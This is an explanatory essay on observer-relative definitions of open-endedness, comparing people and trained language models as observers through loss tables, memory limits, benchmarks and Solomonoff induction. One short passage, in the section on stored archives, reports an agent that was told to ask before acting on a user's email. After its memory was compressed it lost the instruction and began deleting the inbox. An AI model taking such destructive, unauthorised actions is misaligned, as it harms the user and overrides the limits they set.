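# Human and AI observers in definitions of open-endedness

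## The definition and the observer in it

Open-endedness is the capacity of a system to keep producing new and interesting things indefinitely. Biological evolution is the standard example. Over several billion years, it has produced photosynthesis, flight and human brains, and it shows no sign of stopping. Science, technology, music and languages also look open-ended. The term became common in artificial life, a field whose researchers try to recreate lifelike processes in software, hardware or chemistry. Machine learning researchers have since adopted it because they want programs that keep discovering things after people stop setting them problems. Two recent definitions make open-endedness relative to an observer, whoever or whatever judges that the output is still new. For a long time the observer was, in practice, a researcher looking at a screen. A trained AI model can now fill the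 role, so a system might stay open-ended for the model after people can no longer follow its output.

### Why researchers brought in an observer

Part of the trouble with the older definitions is that "end" can mean a stopping point or a goal, as Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*. A roll of the dice has no goal but soon stops. A system caught in a repeating cycle never stops, but it has already reached its goal. Evolution has neither kind of end. They found four families of definition in the literature, which equated open-endedness with perpetual novelty, unbounded evolution, ever-growing complexity, or life itself. All four use terms that are about as hard to define as open-endedness. Perpetual novelty seemed to them necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, and perpetual growth in complexity sufficient but not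 necessary.

They avoided this problem by defining novelty relative to a model, meaning a description of how the system behaves. The arrival of a new species is novel if a biologist's model covers only the species that existed before. If the model already covers the later state, the same event fits within it and is not novel.

Attempts to measure open-endedness without an observer ran into a different problem, because the results could conflict with what people saw. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", a set of measurements meant to show how open-ended an artificial world is, and a simulated world called Geb later passed the most demanding version of the test. But Kenneth Stanley and colleagues write in an essay for the publisher O'Reilly that anyone watching these worlds could see creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, and little else of interest. Many in the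 field trusted the viewers' judgment over the statistics. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, still found no consensus on a standard measure, and *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of lifelike patterns in a simulated world, describes even the definition as a matter of debate.

### The formal definition

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), proposed a definition of open-endedness that includes an observer. The definition draws on a remark by the artificial-life researcher Lisa Soros that an open-ended system will surprise us, but in a way that makes sense in retrospect.

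A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$, where an artifact can be an aircraft design, a game-playing policy, or a proof. An observer $O$ uses the artifacts up to time $t$ to form a statistical model, $\hat{X}_t$, that predicts later artifacts. When the artifact at a later time $T$ appears, the observer compares it with the prediction and records a loss, $\ell(t,T)$, which is larger the worse the prediction was.

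The system is novel to this observer if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The condition means that if the observer stops learning at any moment, then for any future artifact there is a later one that the observer would predict worse. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over any randomness in the artifacts. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the condition with a research lab whose artifacts are its papers, watched by a student at another lab. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics and reads nothing further would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics impossible. Hughes and colleagues also compare the idea to "potential surprise", a concept from economics that G. L. S. Shackle described in 1949. Potential surprise is how surprised a person would be by an outcome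 if, when it happened, they still saw the world as they do today.

The system is learnable to the observer if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here, for any fixed future artifact, an observer must predict it better after seeing more of the sequence leading up to it. Reading more of the lab's earlier papers must help the student guess what is in the later ones. A system is open-ended for an observer exactly when both conditions hold.

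The conditions can both hold, even though they require artifacts to get both harder and easier to predict. For example, suppose the loss for predicting artifact $T$ after seeing $t$ artifacts is $T - t/2$. This loss rises with $T$ and falls as $t$ grows.

| Artifacts seen (t) | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | – | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
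| 3 | – | – | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 3.5 |

Each row shows the losses of an observer who stopped learning at that point. The loss rises by 1 with every step to the right, so the system is novel, and this rise would continue forever if the table were extended without end. The system is also learnable, because the loss on any single artifact, shown in its column, falls by a half with every further artifact the observer has seen.

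The diagonal holds the losses of an observer who sees every artifact and always predicts the next one: 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5. This observer keeps learning but does slightly worse at each step, which the definition doesn't require. If the loss were $(T-t)/t$, rows would still rise and columns would still fall, but the loss on the next artifact would be $1/t$, which shrinks towards zero. Difficulty doesn't have to grow without limit either. If the loss were $1 - 1/T + 1/t$, every row would rise forever but stay below 2. The two inequalities therefore don't distinguish an open-ended system whose observer nearly keeps up with it from one whose observer falls further behind over time.

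Hughes and colleagues make whether a system counts as open-ended depend on the observer. They imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never grasp the principles behind them, so it cannot learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them surprising and can learn from them. An alien superintelligence that already knows everything about flight could analyse each design but would find nothing new in it.

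One working program they give as an example is POET, which trains simulated agents on obstacle courses and keeps altering the courses as the agents improve. The courses are novel because random alterations produce terrain that an observer could not have predicted. Each alteration is small, so the courses are also learnable, since the earlier courses that one came from are a good guide to its present features. But POET will level off once its agents can solve every terrain the program can describe.

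### Two noisy televisions

A definition of this kind has to exclude things that are unpredictable but dull. The usual test case is a television showing static, which Hughes and colleagues use in two versions.

On one television every frame is random noise from a single fixed distribution. An observer can learn the distribution, and its estimate improves with every frame. Once the observer has learned it, only chance remains, and the averaging in the inequalities removes that. In the table, the columns fall but the rows are flat, so this television fails on novelty. Frame 1,000 comes from the same distribution as frame 10 and is on average no harder to predict.

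On the other television, someone periodically switches to a new channel, and each channel is noise from a different, arbitrarily chosen distribution. The observer may experience novelty at every switch. But the old channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history generally does not lower the loss. The columns are flat, and the system fails on learnability. It may not strictly meet the novelty condition either. If the average also runs over the random choice of channels, a channel far in the future is no harder to predict on average than a near one, and the rows are flat as well.

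Hughes and colleagues apply the reasoning from the fixed-noise television to foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie today's chatbots. A model trained once on a fixed dataset cannot be open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, since the observer will eventually have learned all there is to learn. This argument is narrower than it may seem, because developers retrain models on fresh data, some of it produced by the models' interactions with people and the world. Hughes and colleagues accept that one could then deny that the distribution is fixed. They also accept that a model that recombines ideas within its context, with some external check on validity, could in principle be open-ended.

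### The horizon, the loss and the looser versions

No observer watches forever, so the definition includes a time horizon, $\tau$, that limits how long the observer looks. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon $\tau$ if the conditions hold for $t$ and $T$ below $\tau$, and infinitely open-ended if they hold however long the horizon grows. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Human observers kept seeing new capabilities for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off because the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network were limited. AdA's horizon is thus roughly a month. Read literally, the finite version can hold only if a harder artifact may arrive after the horizon, because one of the artifacts before the horizon must be the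 hardest, and no harder one follows it before the horizon.

The word "interesting" appears nowhere in the definition, although everybody agrees that open-ended systems produce interesting things. Hughes and colleagues account for interest through the loss, treating an artifact's interesting features as the ones whose prediction errors the observer counts. The student reading the lab's papers, for example, ignores the font and attends closely to a new method that beats earlier results. Two observers who predict equally well can therefore disagree about the same system because they count different errors.

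A footnote in the paper limits that freedom. The observer must fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system, and the loss must treat artifacts and predictions the same way. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent others that are novel and learnable, and credit the system with them.

Learnability as written is very strict. Every additional artifact has to improve the prediction of every later one. A single misleading paper, or one on an unrelated subject, is enough to disqualify a lab. Hughes and colleagues concede the point and offer a more practical version, in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise as the observer sees more:

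$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T)\geq \ell(t,T)\big)<\delta.$$

They leave open whether $\delta$ should be constant or vary with the times involved. A constant $\delta$ would allow setbacks at the same rate for ever, while a $\delta$ that shrinks as $T$ grows would require them to become rare. They suggest relaxing the novelty condition similarly, to require that the loss be unlikely to fall as $T$ increases. This version is in one respect stricter than the original. A system that alternates easy artifacts with ever more difficult ones satisfies the original condition, which requires only that a harder artifact eventually appear, but its loss falls at every second step.

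Their last variant replaces prediction with compression. The two are closely related because a good code can use fewer bits for outcomes to which a predictor gives a higher probability. An outcome given a probability of one in eight, for example, can be stored in three bits. In this version, the observer has a compression scheme, $C_{h_t}$, that depends on the history $h_t$ seen so far and turns any artifact into a string of zeros and ones. The system is novel if, for a fixed history, there is always a later artifact that needs a longer string. It is learnable if a longer history shortens the string for any given artifact. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that this version is equivalent to the original definition under suitable conditions.

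Compression can also be lossy, as when a photograph is stored in less space but loses some detail. Each cell of the table then holds a curve instead of a number, showing how many bits the observer needs at each level of tolerated error. Novelty means that the observer needs more bits along a row, and learnability means that it needs fewer down a column. One can require this at every level of error or only on average, so the compression version is a small family of definitions.

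### Neighbouring accounts

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, had published a simpler definition the year before. They thought that earlier attempts combined too many properties, such as autonomy, intrinsic motivation and the capacity for abstraction, and they wanted to isolate the one element specific to open-endedness. In their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce a token (their term for an artifact) that is new from that observer's perspective. Because there is always another new token to come, the process must produce infinitely many distinct ones. The observer can be a human user whose standards nobody can inspect, or an algorithm with an explicit measure of novelty.

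Sigaud and colleagues' definition does not require learnability, and one of their own examples shows why this matters. A process that sets the goals "count to 1", "count to 2", "count to 3" and so on is open-ended for a naive observer, because each number is new. Sigaud and colleagues regard this as trivial, and suggest that a demanding observer could insist on tokens that are "substantially new" or "interestingly new". Hughes and colleagues try to specify what such an observer would require. Once their observer has learned the pattern, it can predict every later number perfectly, so counting fails on novelty. Static on a screen is a harder case for Sigaud and colleagues' definition, because an observer who compares frames pixel by pixel will keep seeing new patterns. Neither definition requires the system to get better at anything. Sigaud and colleagues name this as the main limitation of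 their definition, and Hughes and colleagues require only the observer to improve.

The idea that interest lies in the observer's own learning is older than both. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, described an agent that constantly compresses its record of everything it has observed. The agent finds data it can compress well regular and beautiful, but beauty it already knows is boring. It is interested when its compression improves, because data that looked random turn out to have a pattern and the record gets shorter. Interestingness is therefore the first derivative of subjective beauty, its rate of change as the agent learns, and an unusually large jump is a discovery. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, added that the observer is computationally limited and that its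 interest lasts only while the learning curve is steep. He applied the principle to infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians as well as to artificial systems.

Both noisy televisions are boring on this account. The fixed one becomes boring as soon as the agent knows its distribution, and the switching one is boring because knowledge of old channels never shortens the description of the next. A simpler kind of curiosity, which rewards an agent for prediction error alone, does worse because static never becomes predictable, so the agent will watch it indefinitely.

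Compression progress resembles the fall from one cell to the next down a column of the table, which is a constant half in the made-up example. The match is loose because Schmidhuber measures progress on data that the agent already holds, whereas learnability concerns artifacts that have yet to appear. He also measures how interesting something is, while Hughes and colleagues require only that the loss go down by any amount. They also require that harder artifacts keep appearing. Whether compression progress captures what people mean by interesting is a separate question, and Soros and colleagues remark that the theory has won little approval.

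### The dispute over subjectivity

If whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is watching, open-endedness may not be a property of the system. Hughes and colleagues trace this worry to Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros (2016) and to Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham (2023). The two pairs doubt, for different reasons, that an objective measure exists.

Stanley's argument concerns value. In the O'Reilly essay, he and his colleagues give the example of a bicycle with gears, which is an impressive innovation in a world with hills and people who want to get up them, but would impress nobody on a flat planet. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could measure innovation without reference to its context. They do not see this as a disaster, because AI has advanced without an agreed measure of intelligence, and they think researchers can formalise subjective notions such as impressiveness.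 In *Art In The Sciences Of The Artificial*, Stanley (2018) went further and argued that researchers who build artificial systems may gain more than they lose by allowing some subjectivity into their discussions.

Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that any measure rests on a model of how the system behaves, and that an open-ended system will eventually do something the model does not cover. Their example is Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are small programs, in which parasites and their hosts entered an arms race. In *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) summarise the procedure as starting with a general measure of evolutionary activity, seeing what the system has produced, and then devising new measures for those particular innovations. Stepney and Hickinbotham expect every study of an open-ended system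 to need both the general measure and the specific ones.

Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once someone specifies the observer. The claim that a system is open-ended for a particular observer is true or false, so researchers can prove theorems about it or test it experimentally. If the observers are people, researchers can measure how well they predict the system. Hughes and colleagues also raise the open question of whether all reasonable observers would eventually reach the same verdict.

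This seems right as an answer to Stanley, and he might well accept it, since it makes the context part of the claim. "Measurable" still needs some qualification. Learnability must hold for every pair of times, so one clear counterexample refutes it. Novelty requires only that each artifact be followed, at some later time, by a harder one. No finite run can refute that, because the harder artifact may still appear, and no finite run can confirm it. Sigaud and colleagues met the same difficulty with their definition and proposed to extrapolate from the rate at which an agent finds new goals. They would count the agent as open-ended if the total keeps growing, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off. The averages in the inequalities are also difficult to estimate, because Hughes and colleagues note that an observer would need to watch identical copies of the system. This is possible for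 a simulation, which can be run many times, but not for the history of science, which has happened only once.

Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection holds up better against the reply. Fixing the observer also fixes the loss, which determines which features of an artifact count. If the system starts to innovate in a feature that the loss ignores, the fixed observer will not detect it. Stepney and Hickinbotham would respond by creating a new measure for that feature, but the footnote forbids this because it requires the loss to be fixed in advance. An observer could avoid the problem by counting every detail of every artifact from the start, but then the font a theorem is printed in would matter as much as the theorem. Neither side has shown how to choose a loss broad enough to cover unforeseen innovations but narrow enough to exclude trivia.

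Whoever runs the measurement chooses the observer, and Hughes and colleagues list three methods already available. Researchers can ask people to rate artifacts for novelty and learnability, ask a large language model the same questions, or train a statistical model on the artifacts as they arrive and record its errors. The definition allows any observer, including AI systems, but Hughes and colleagues call humans the pre-eminent class of observers for AI research because the aim is to produce things of value to people.

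## How a trained model differs from a person as an observer

To judge whether a system is open-ended, an observer needs some prior knowledge, a memory of the artifacts so far, enough computation to make a prediction, and a loss to score it. Hughes and colleagues expect observers with different knowledge, cognitive abilities and timescales to judge the same system differently. People and trained models differ on all of these, and some of the differences favour people while others favour models. A model may also not learn from what it sees, which people do by default.

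### Two more observers of the same sequence

The earlier loss table used a made-up sequence in which the loss on artifact $T$ after $t$ artifacts was $T-t/2$, and the system was open-ended. Another observer that watched the same artifacts but could remember only two of them would gain nothing from any artifact after the second, so its loss would be $T-\min(t,2)/2$.

| Artifacts seen (t) | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 |
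|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | – | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | – | – | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 5.0 |

Every row still rises by 1 at each step, so the system remains novel. In the column for the fourth artifact, however, the loss falls from 3.5 to 3.0 and then stays there. Learnability requires the loss to fall with every further artifact, so it fails from the fourth artifact on. If the memory holds $m$ artifacts, learnability fails from artifact $m+2$ on, so a larger memory only postpones the failure.

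A third observer knows the rule that generates the sequence and predicts every artifact perfectly, so every cell in its table is zero. No later artifact is harder to predict than an earlier one, so novelty fails. Under a strict reading, learnability also fails, because a loss of zero cannot decrease.

These two observers roughly match the mouse and the alien who look at aircraft designs in Hughes and colleagues' example. The mouse is even worse off than the observer with room for two artifacts, since no number of designs would help it predict the next. The alien corresponds to the observer with the table of zeros. Hughes and colleagues count the designs as learnable for the alien because it could still analyse and understand them, but their inequality is stricter, since it excludes any understanding the observer had before the first design arrived.

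### Prior knowledge

Models are trained on far more words than any person encounters. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) estimates that a typical English-speaking child encounters no more than 100 million words by age 12. Developers have trained models such as Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion words, 150,000 times that number.

Oh and Linzen compare how well people and models predict the next word of a text. People read predictable words faster, so the time they spend on a word indicates how well they predicted it. In early studies, the models that predicted text best also matched human reading times best. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, with larger and more powerful models matching reading times less well, because the newest models predict the text much better than readers do. The mismatch is especially clear for proper names.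 A model will readily complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", while many readers never knew the answer or have forgotten it.

A strong model used as a stand-in for human observers may predict artifacts that would surprise nearly everyone, which could lead researchers to conclude too early that the novelty has ended. Making the model weaker can help. Models trained on less text match human reading times better, and some training on biology and physics textbooks improves the match with readers who know those subjects, although too much makes it worse. Researchers might therefore be able to tune a model observer to a particular audience. But the evidence comes from people reading stories and newspapers, and nobody has shown that the same adjustment works for predicting designs or proofs.

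Differences in prior knowledge matter among people too. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and other board games by playing against itself. The artifacts are the successive policies, or ways of playing, that training produces. An expert finds new policies surprising and can learn from them. An average player finds the policies surprising earlier in training, but at some point can no longer learn from them because the style is too unusual. An oracle who already knows a Nash strategy for Go, which no opponent can exploit, never finds the policies novel.

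The conclusion about the oracle depends on the loss, because Hughes and colleagues assume that the oracle predicts how often each policy would beat it. An oracle that tried to predict moves could still make errors, since knowing the best move is not enough to predict which mistake a half-trained program will make. Hughes and colleagues add that a sequence can be open-ended for the expert and still leave parts of the game unexplored. Other researchers later found policies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

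### Memory

Hughes and colleagues also imagine a person reading a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia, ordered from simple articles to complex ones. Occasionally an article is less predictable than any before it, and earlier articles help with later ones because human knowledge is interlinked. The reader finds the sequence open-ended until their memory fills up and they begin to forget. If they forget what a derivative is, for example, they will find the article on the chain rule harder than they would have earlier. Their loss then rises, whereas the loss of the observer with room for two artifacts only stopped falling.

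Which condition fails depends on how broad the subject is. A reader who read only about elliptic curve cryptography would have few enough articles to understand them all, and the novelty condition would then fail instead.

Language models and people forget text differently. Most current models use the transformer, a network design that keeps a representation of every word in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. The window can hold tens of thousands to millions of words, and Oh and Linzen point out that the early words do not fade as they do in human memory. When a text repeats a passage, models give the second occurrence a probability close to one. People predict it less accurately, and they do not read it as much faster as they would if they remembered the passage word for word. When researchers restricted models' access to earlier words, the models'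 predictions usually came closer to human reading times.

Hughes and colleagues infer from the Wikipedia example that a superhuman AI may still consider itself open-ended after people have stopped considering it so. They also observe that human technology stays open-ended for people only because people can compress what they know into a form that fits in their collective memory. A model with a very large memory may therefore be more like a research community, whose members each remember a part and write the rest down, than like a single reader. The definition allows groups such as companies or governments to be observers.

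### Computing budget and speed

The user of a model can often choose how much computation it spends on a problem, whereas a person's brain runs on about 20 watts whatever the task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, contains a rough comparison. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could carry forward only the notes it selected, scored 17.5% at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at its highest. The run at the highest setting cost about $26,000. Human participants received $115 for attempting about nine games in a session, or roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimated the energy a participant's brain used, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity.

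The price of a model run covers hardware and other costs as well as electricity, so these figures do not measure efficiency. They suggest that a model observer can have a large budget and that its judgment can change with the setting. An observer with too little computation can also miss structure in the artifacts, which matters for whether different observers must agree.

The definition does not include speed, because $t$ counts artifacts rather than hours. If two observers have the same loss table, a system is equally open-ended for both, even if one needs a minute per artifact and the other a year. Speed begins to matter when the system produces artifacts faster than the observer can take them in. An observer who has time to read only every second artifact in the made-up sequence learns nothing from the ones they skip, so their loss is $T-\lfloor t/2\rfloor/2$, where the brackets mean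 rounding down to a whole number. Each column then falls in steps with flat stretches between them, so strict learnability fails. Strict learnability holds again if the observer treats each pair of artifacts as a single one, but this gives them a coarser view of the system.

Hughes and colleagues name timescale as a difference between observers but give no figures for how fast people or models can follow a sequence. A community can follow one faster by dividing up the reading. Copies of a model can do the same, but each copy then has only its share of the artifacts in context, and somebody or something has to combine what the copies learned.

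### What the loss counts

Developers train most language models to predict the next word, and the loss counts errors on every word, including those a human reader would skip. People are more selective, and often cannot say exactly what they are selecting for. A researcher can write down a different loss for a model and check that it stays the same throughout an experiment, as the definition requires. This is harder with people because their sense of what matters may shift as they learn. Such shifts help them notice unexpected kinds of innovation, but losses recorded in different years may not be comparable as a result.

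A model's predictions are also easier to measure than a person's, because a model assigns a probability to any outcome, while researchers have to infer people's predictions from their behaviour. In the traditional method, the cloze task, people complete a sentence such as "I purchased a", and researchers count how often each word comes up. This works for common answers, but Oh and Linzen say that comparing two unlikely words would take responses from many millions of participants. The novelty condition is about artifacts that become ever less predictable, so it relies on human losses in the cases where they are hardest to measure.

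A second advantage is that researchers can fill in a row of the loss table by saving a copy of the model after it has seen $t$ artifacts and testing that copy on an artifact that appears years later. People cannot set aside what they learn in the meantime, so a study with human observers would need new participants for every row, each of whom had seen the first $t$ artifacts and none of the later ones.

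### Observers that stop learning

The saved copy that is so convenient for measuring novelty is useless for measuring learnability. The notation of Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, makes it easy to see why. They restate Hughes and colleagues' definition with an explicit state for the observer, $M_t=\mathrm{Obs}(A_{1:t})$, which the observer computes from the artifacts $A_1$ to $A_t$ and uses for its predictions. Suppose the observer is frozen and receives no record of earlier artifacts. Its state is then the same whatever the history, so $M_t=M_{t'}$ for any two times, and

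$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]=\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Learnability requires the left side to be smaller than the right, which is never true for this observer. No system is therefore learnable for it, so none is open-ended. This applies to biological evolution as well as television static, although evolution may still count as novel.

The relaxed version of learnability tolerates failures with a probability below $\delta$, but it still fails here because the loss stays level every time. If the observer's answers vary at random, as a chatbot's usually do, the later loss will be at least as large as the earlier one in at least half of cases, so the condition fails for any $\delta$ up to one half.

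The argument applies whenever researchers show a fixed model one artifact at a time and ask how learnable that artifact is. The model may estimate well what somebody else could learn, but its answers are not evidence that the system is learnable for the model itself. To provide that evidence, the model's predictions have to depend on the history of earlier artifacts. Researchers can supply this history without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

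#### Earlier artifacts in the context window

One way is to put the earlier artifacts into the model's context window. Models can learn a pattern from examples there without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The size of the window limits how many artifacts the model can use. If each artifact is a 10,000-word paper and the window holds a million words, 100 papers fit. In the made-up sequence, learnability would then fail from the 102nd paper.

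Models may also use a long history inefficiently. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained small transformers to predict the values of unknown wave-like functions from noisy examples, and compared them with the best possible statistical method for the task. The transformers did almost as well with few examples, but often needed about 1.5 times as many examples as that method to reach high accuracy. This inefficiency alone would not make a system unlearnable, because the definition requires only that the loss keep falling, and the errors of in-context learners generally do fall with more examples. But Joo and Klabjan also found signs that these learners may lack consistency, meaning that their errors may not eventually shrink to the minimum as examples accumulate. They argue that the inefficiency is inherent to in-context learning and that larger models are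 unlikely to remove it.

*Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) describes a more direct conflict with learnability. A longer context gives a perfect predictor more information, but it is harder for an actual model to use well. As the context grows, the loss therefore falls and then rises. Past the best length, a model given more of the sequence predicts worse, like the Wikipedia reader who has begun to forget. The best length is longer for stronger models, so progress in AI should extend the range over which a model can act as a learning observer.

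*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten leading models learn from context. It gave them 500 long texts containing knowledge that was new to them, such as the laws of an invented country, and set 1,899 tasks that depended on that knowledge. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, the models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst, solving 11.8%, on the tasks closest to an observer's work, which required them to infer laws from experimental data or reason within a simulated environment.

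Newer models are far better at learning unfamiliar games. The news site The Decoder reported that when the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched, people had solved all 135 of its environments and every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the next models sometimes beat a level without learning the game. GPT-6 Astra then reached 99.9% in its best run. At its highest setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed three developers' models above 97%, but Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model released that month, scored 2.55%. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the choice between a model and a person. The games are short and have fixed rules and goals, so a perfect score does not show how long a model could follow a sequence that never ends.

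#### A stored archive

When the history no longer fits in its context window, a model can keep notes or search a store of past artifacts. These records can grow indefinitely, but the model can still read only as much at once as fits in the window, so its predictions depend on what it wrote down and what it retrieves.

Memory made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. ARC Prize tested the model at the highest reasoning setting and changed only what it could remember between runs. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations.

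Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* comes closer to measuring learnability. It has six sequences of related tasks, such as fixing successive problems in one codebase or playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Each system works through a sequence twice, once with its history and once with its memory reset before every task, and the difference in performance is its gain. All twelve systems had a positive average gain. For GPT-5.4, the gain on a normalised scale was 0.189 with the history in its context, 0.156 with a notepad, and 0.224 with a memory add-on called Mem0. Another add-on, ACE, produced a gain of only 0.077. A positive average means that history helped overall, but learnability is a stronger condition, and individual tasks may have added nothing or made the next one harder. Snorkel AI and its partners are still working on human baselines.

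An archive can also lose something important. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent running on the OpenClaw software that was told to ask before acting on a user's email. When its memory filled up, the software compressed the history, the instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting the inbox. An observer that summarises its history faces a similar risk, because it has to select what to keep before it is clear which details will help with later artifacts.

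#### Retraining

Retraining on the new artifacts puts the history into the model's weights, so it no longer takes up space in the context window. But developers retrain models only at intervals, and a model without other memory does not change between retrainings. Its losses therefore fall in steps, like those of the person who reads every second artifact.

Retraining also makes it harder to say what caused an improvement. The definition depends on whether the system's own earlier artifacts made the later ones easier to predict, but developers usually add a great deal of other data at the same time. To isolate the effect of the earlier artifacts, researchers would have to train the model twice, with and without them. The same problem arises with people, who also learn from other sources between artifacts, and researchers cannot run this comparison on the same person.

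### When the foundation model is the system

These differences are also relevant to Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that a foundation model trained on fixed data is not open-ended for an observer who can model that data. Because the foundation model learned the data, Hughes and colleagues infer that such an observer is possible.

Another large model might be such an observer, but a person could not be, because nobody can remember more than a tiny part of these models' training data. Hughes and colleagues accept that a foundation model may therefore seem open-ended to people if the subject is broad enough, just as Wikipedia would. An observing model may eventually conclude that the system is not open-ended because it knows too much to find the outputs novel. A person may eventually reach the same conclusion because they remember too little to keep learning from the outputs. On narrower tasks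 such as planning, people can see the limits sooner.

Retraining on fresh data complicates this conclusion, but some researchers worry that models trained on other models' output will degrade, an effect they call model collapse. Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful and see fresh data as part of a route to open-ended systems. But fresh data would not be enough by itself. If each new version of a model were unrelated to the last, earlier versions would not help an observer predict later ones, as with the television that keeps switching to unrelated channels.

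The other complication arises when a model recombines ideas in its context and an outside check, such as an experiment, shows which combinations work. The results would be new information even to an observer who knew every document in the training set. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless doubt that developers could efficiently collect a fixed dataset that would teach a model to be open-ended. They think a system has to keep adapting to the artifacts it has already produced and to what its observer has come to believe.

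## Whether different observers must come to agree

People and trained models can judge the same system differently, but their judgments might converge if both watched for long enough. Hughes and colleagues leave this question open but sketch an argument for convergence. They say their definition is only as subjective as the notion of predictability behind it, and one may believe that an objective notion exists.

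### The argument from ideal prediction

Hughes and colleagues take Solomonoff induction as their objective notion. It is a theoretical method for predicting any sequence, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1960. They assume that this method correctly measures how predictable something is, and they count an observer as reasonable if the observer's predictions eventually come close to the method's. All reasonable observers would then end up making nearly the same predictions, so they conclude that such observers would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended.

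Solomonoff induction treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As data arrive, the predictor discards every program whose output doesn't match them. The remaining programs then vote on what comes next, in proportion to their weights. After the digits 01010101, most of the weight lies with short programs that keep alternating, and very little with longer programs that print those eight digits and then do something else. The total weight behind a sequence that begins with $x$ is

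$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x\ldots}2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits.

The method needs no knowledge of the subject. It assumes only that some program generates the data or the probabilities behind them. If this assumption holds, the method's predictions approach the true probabilities as data accumulate.

### Why real observers may not converge

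Nobody can run Solomonoff induction. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print anything more. Real observers can only test some programs, each for a limited time.

Hughes and colleagues ask only for an approximation, but no observer that runs on a computer can provide one for every system. For any such observer, somebody could write a program that simulates it, finds the digit it considers more likely to come next, and prints the other one, so that the observer is wrong every time. Solomonoff induction would make only a limited number of serious mistakes on this output, because the program is only slightly longer than the observer's code. Every model observer therefore has some system on which it never comes to resemble the ideal, and so does every person if a computer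 could in principle simulate people. Few natural systems are likely to produce such consistent errors, but more data will not always bring a competent observer closer to the ideal.

Even observers that converge may take a very long time to do so. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so two ideal predictors that use different languages start with different weights. The length of a translator between the languages limits this difference. If the translator is 5 kilobytes, or 40,000 bits, one predictor may need up to 40,000 more bits of evidence than the other to settle on the same pattern. At one bit a day, gathering that extra evidence would take almost 110 years.

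Observers who eventually agree on predictions may still disagree about whether a system is open-ended. An observer who is misled early has already recorded a violation of strict learnability, and better predictions later do not remove it. Hughes and colleagues' conclusion would require a version of the definition that ignores some initial period.

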